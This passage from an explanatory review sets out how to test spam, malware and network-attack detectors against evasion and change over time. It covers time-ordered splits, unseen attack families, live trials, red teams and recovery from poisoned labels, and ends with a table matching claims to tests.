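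The researchers built the attacks against a simple stand-in detector, then tested the target detectors on the altered apps. They measured accuracy under attack, the share of altered apps that a detector still labels correctly, and compared it with the same measure on apps from the training year. The loss in accuracy tended to grow with the gap between training and test years. The rank correlations were between 0.56 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that the loss grew with every increase in the gap.

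This doesn't by itself show that older detectors are easier to evade, because accuracy under attack also falls when a detector gets worse at labelling unaltered apps. Suppose a detector is 90% accurate and an attack flips one in ten of its correct labels, which leaves 81%. If the detector's accuracy later falls to 70% and the attack still flips one in ten, accuracy under attack is 63%, which is 18 percentage points lower even though the attack works no better than before.

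The attack success rate, the share of correct labels that the attack flips, helps separate these effects. For detectors that used system calls, accuracy under attack fell by about 17 or 18 points, yet the attack flipped only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct labels, so nearly all of that loss must be ordinary ageing. For detectors that used the declared facts, the attack flipped 18% to 22% of correct labels, but the median ratio of this rate to the training-year rate was about 1, which means the typical attack was no more successful on later apps than on those from the training year.

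For some detectors trained on the earliest years of declared facts, however, attack success rose with time, and accuracy under attack fell faster than ordinary accuracy. The researchers suggest that later apps may lie closer to the boundary between malicious and harmless, so a smaller change is enough to cross it.

The same thing could happen with spam and leave recall unchanged. Suppose a detector flags messages whose odds of being spam are at least 9 to 1. It catches one message at 125 to 1 and another at 10 to 1, and both count equally towards recall. To get the first message through, the spammer has to divide its odds by nearly 14, while a slight reduction is enough for the second. If next year's spam mostly scores just above the threshold, a time-ordered test will show steady recall even though evasion has become much easier. Testers can check for this by reporting how far above the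 threshold the caught messages score.

Retraining had mixed effects. The table gives results for apps run on real phones. Each figure summarises many detectors and pairs of years, so accuracy under attack can't be calculated from the other two columns.

| Features | Training data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct labels flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared facts | One year | 86% | 60% | 18% |
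| Declared facts | All years so far | 87% | 62% | 24% |
| Declared facts | Last three years | 86% | 53% | 28% |
| System calls | One year | 78% | 77% | 0.2% |
| System calls | All years so far | 69% | 67% | 2.6% |
| System calls | Last three years | 69% | 68% | 1.5% |

These summary figures contradict the researchers' conclusion that retraining on all past years reduces attack success. With declared facts, this retraining slightly raised accuracy under attack, but the attack flipped a larger share of correct labels. A detector that keeps up with new apps can therefore still be easier to fool. With system calls, retraining lowered accuracy even without an attack.

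The attacks altered the lists of numbers that represent apps, not the apps themselves. Nobody checked that an app with the changed permissions or system calls would install, run and still do harm, so real attackers might not manage the same changes. The attacks also targeted a stand-in detector, and an attack built for each real detector could have done better. One of the two attack methods had almost no effect because rounding its changes to valid values removed most of them. The researchers rightly don't treat its zero success rate as a sign of robustness.

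### Altered attacks and new attacks on networks

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, compared how well network attack detectors catch altered versions of known attacks with how well they catch families of attacks absent from training. Direct evasion tests measure the first ability, and the second resembles catching a new spam campaign. Zaro had planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones and included unseen families only to check that this worked. It didn't, so the study shifted to investigating why.

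Zaro trained four types of detector on a corrected public collection of network traffic and set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker could change 42 of 82 features, mostly the sizes and timing of what the attacking computer sends, and could at most roughly double a typical feature's value. To test detection of unseen families, he left out one of six families, retrained the detector and measured how much of that family it caught. The table gives the lowest detection rate under any of the attacks and the average detection rate for unseen families.

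| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost, another set of decision trees | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer, a second neural network | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Every detector did much better on altered attacks than on unseen families. The two tree-based detectors did equally well on altered attacks, but the random forest caught almost twice as much from the unseen families as the other did. A buyer who saw only the results for altered attacks would have had no reason to choose the random forest over the other tree-based detector.

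The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.60, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Four detectors are too few for a useful test, because they can be ranked in only 24 ways and even perfect agreement would arise by chance one time in 24. Zaro also cites work by Taori and colleagues on hundreds of image classifiers, in which robustness to artificial changes carried over very little to natural ones.

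Zaro ran an exact search on a sample of the traffic and found that, for at least 99.8% of it, no permitted change would get past the tree-based detectors, so a weak attack doesn't explain their high scores. But this result covers only the changes he allowed. He suspects, but hasn't tested, that the trees rely on features the attacker couldn't change, such as the victim's replies. A spam detector could look robust for the same reason if the test lets the attacker change only the words.

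Zaro then repeated the experiment for three of the detectors with a time-ordered split, training on the earliest 70% of each family and testing on the latest 30%.

| Detector | Altered attacks, random split | Altered attacks, time-ordered | Unseen families, random split | Unseen families, time-ordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 99.8% | 98.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 98.2% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
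| Neural network | 90.9% | 80.3% | 25.8% | 18.2% |

The tree-based detectors lost less than two points on altered attacks, while the convolutional network lost almost eleven. The gap between altered and unseen attacks stayed wide for all three. False positive rates rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, because Zaro had set the thresholds on earlier traffic. An operator would notice about 50% more false alarms, but a test that only attacks the detector would not measure this increase.

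These small changes give little evidence of how the detectors' performance would change over time. The traffic comes from five days of recording, so the later part of a family may be only hours or days newer than the earlier part. Splitting each family separately also breaks the order constraint, because training traffic from one family can be newer than test traffic from another. The people who staged the recorded attacks were not responding to any of these detectors.

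Zaro's attacks also changed features rather than real traffic, and most of the altered records were internally inconsistent. For example, the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes divided by the duration. He reran most of the attacks with these inconsistencies repaired and got similar results, so they probably matter less here than they might. But even a consistent record may describe traffic that nobody could send. Similarly, an attack on a spam detector could produce word counts that no readable message would have. An evasion test should therefore end with a complete, readable message.

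The results for unseen families also varied a lot between runs. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans (probes for open connections on a computer) in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three, depending on the random data sample and random training settings. A spam tester who holds out one large campaign and trains once could get a high or low result by chance.

### Live trials and red teams

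In a live trial, the detector labels mail as it arrives, so no future messages can leak into the test, and the detector can check blocklists as they stand at that moment. The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) announced such a trial for 2008. According to the call for entries in KDnuggets' *CEAS 2008 Spam Filtering Challenge* (2008), filters would process a live e-mail stream delivered over standard protocols. A separate task used private mail collections and the TREC software. The organisers planned to score each filter by the area under the ROC curve and by a measure that combines its error rates on spam and ham.

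The tentative dates for the competition were 5 to 7 August. Three days is long enough to compare how filters handle that week's spam, including any new campaigns, but almost certainly too short for spammers to notice a competing filter, work out what it blocks and change their messages. If the filter only labels a copy of the mail, spammers may never learn that it exists.

Spammers are more likely to notice a new detector if it protects more of their recipients. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages and one recipient in ten thousand responds, so he gets about 100 responses. Chance alone would often change that number by ten. If the detector blocks all his messages to 1% of the recipients, he loses about one response, which is too few to notice. If it protects half of them, he loses about 50, which is much more than the usual variation.

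Even a spammer who notices that fewer messages are getting through needs time to find the cause, test new versions and send enough of them for the tester to measure a change. Since techniques such as HTML disguises took years to fade, a live trial of adaptation should probably run for months at least, with a comparison group that keeps the old detector.

A red team, a group of people assigned to attack the detector, can respond to it much sooner than later data can be collected. Its members can write complete messages, combine tricks and abandon an approach that isn't working, as spammers do. They may lack a spammer's experience and infrastructure. They also don't lose money if a message stops selling, so someone else should judge whether each altered message would still serve its purpose.

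One round of red-teaming can make the repair that follows look better than it is. Li and colleagues retrained their detector on altered messages, and the success rate of the most effective attack fell from 20% to 4.8%, but they tested it with the same kinds of change they had used for retraining. A red team in its next round would look for other changes. If the time the team needs to evade the detector rises from two hours in the first round to ten in the second and 40 in the third, the repairs are making evasion harder, whereas a constant two hours means that each repair has only blocked one trick.

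### Recovery and the choice of test

Recovery needs its own test because a detector that is easy to evade may still be useful if it learns quickly from new labels. The tester can mix the red team's successful messages into a stream of ordinary mail, supply labels after a realistic delay, and record how long recall takes to return to its earlier level at the same false positive rate, after which the red team should attack again.

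Attackers can also exploit a detector that learns from new labels by supplying false ones. Li and colleagues simulated false spam reports about harmless messages that contained a well-known brand name. When these messages made up 1% of the spam in the training data, the detector flagged up to 54% of other harmless messages with that name. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points, so the problem would be hard to see in a monthly average. A test of recovery should therefore include some false reports.

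| Claim about the detector | Test that bears on it | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It works on next month's spam | A time-ordered test in monthly steps, with spam and ham from the same months | Monthly recall and false positive rate at a threshold set in advance |
| It recognises new campaigns | Later mail, scored before the detector has a label from each campaign | Recall averaged over campaigns |
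| It withstands a spammer with test access | A direct evasion test that produces complete, working messages | The cost or number of trials needed to get a message through |
| It keeps working after spammers notice it | A live trial lasting months, with a comparison group | Changes in spam and in recall for both groups |
| It recovers after evasion | Successful evasions fed to the updated detector with delayed and some false labels, then a new attack | Time and labels needed to restore recall at the same false positive rate, and the cost of the next evasion |
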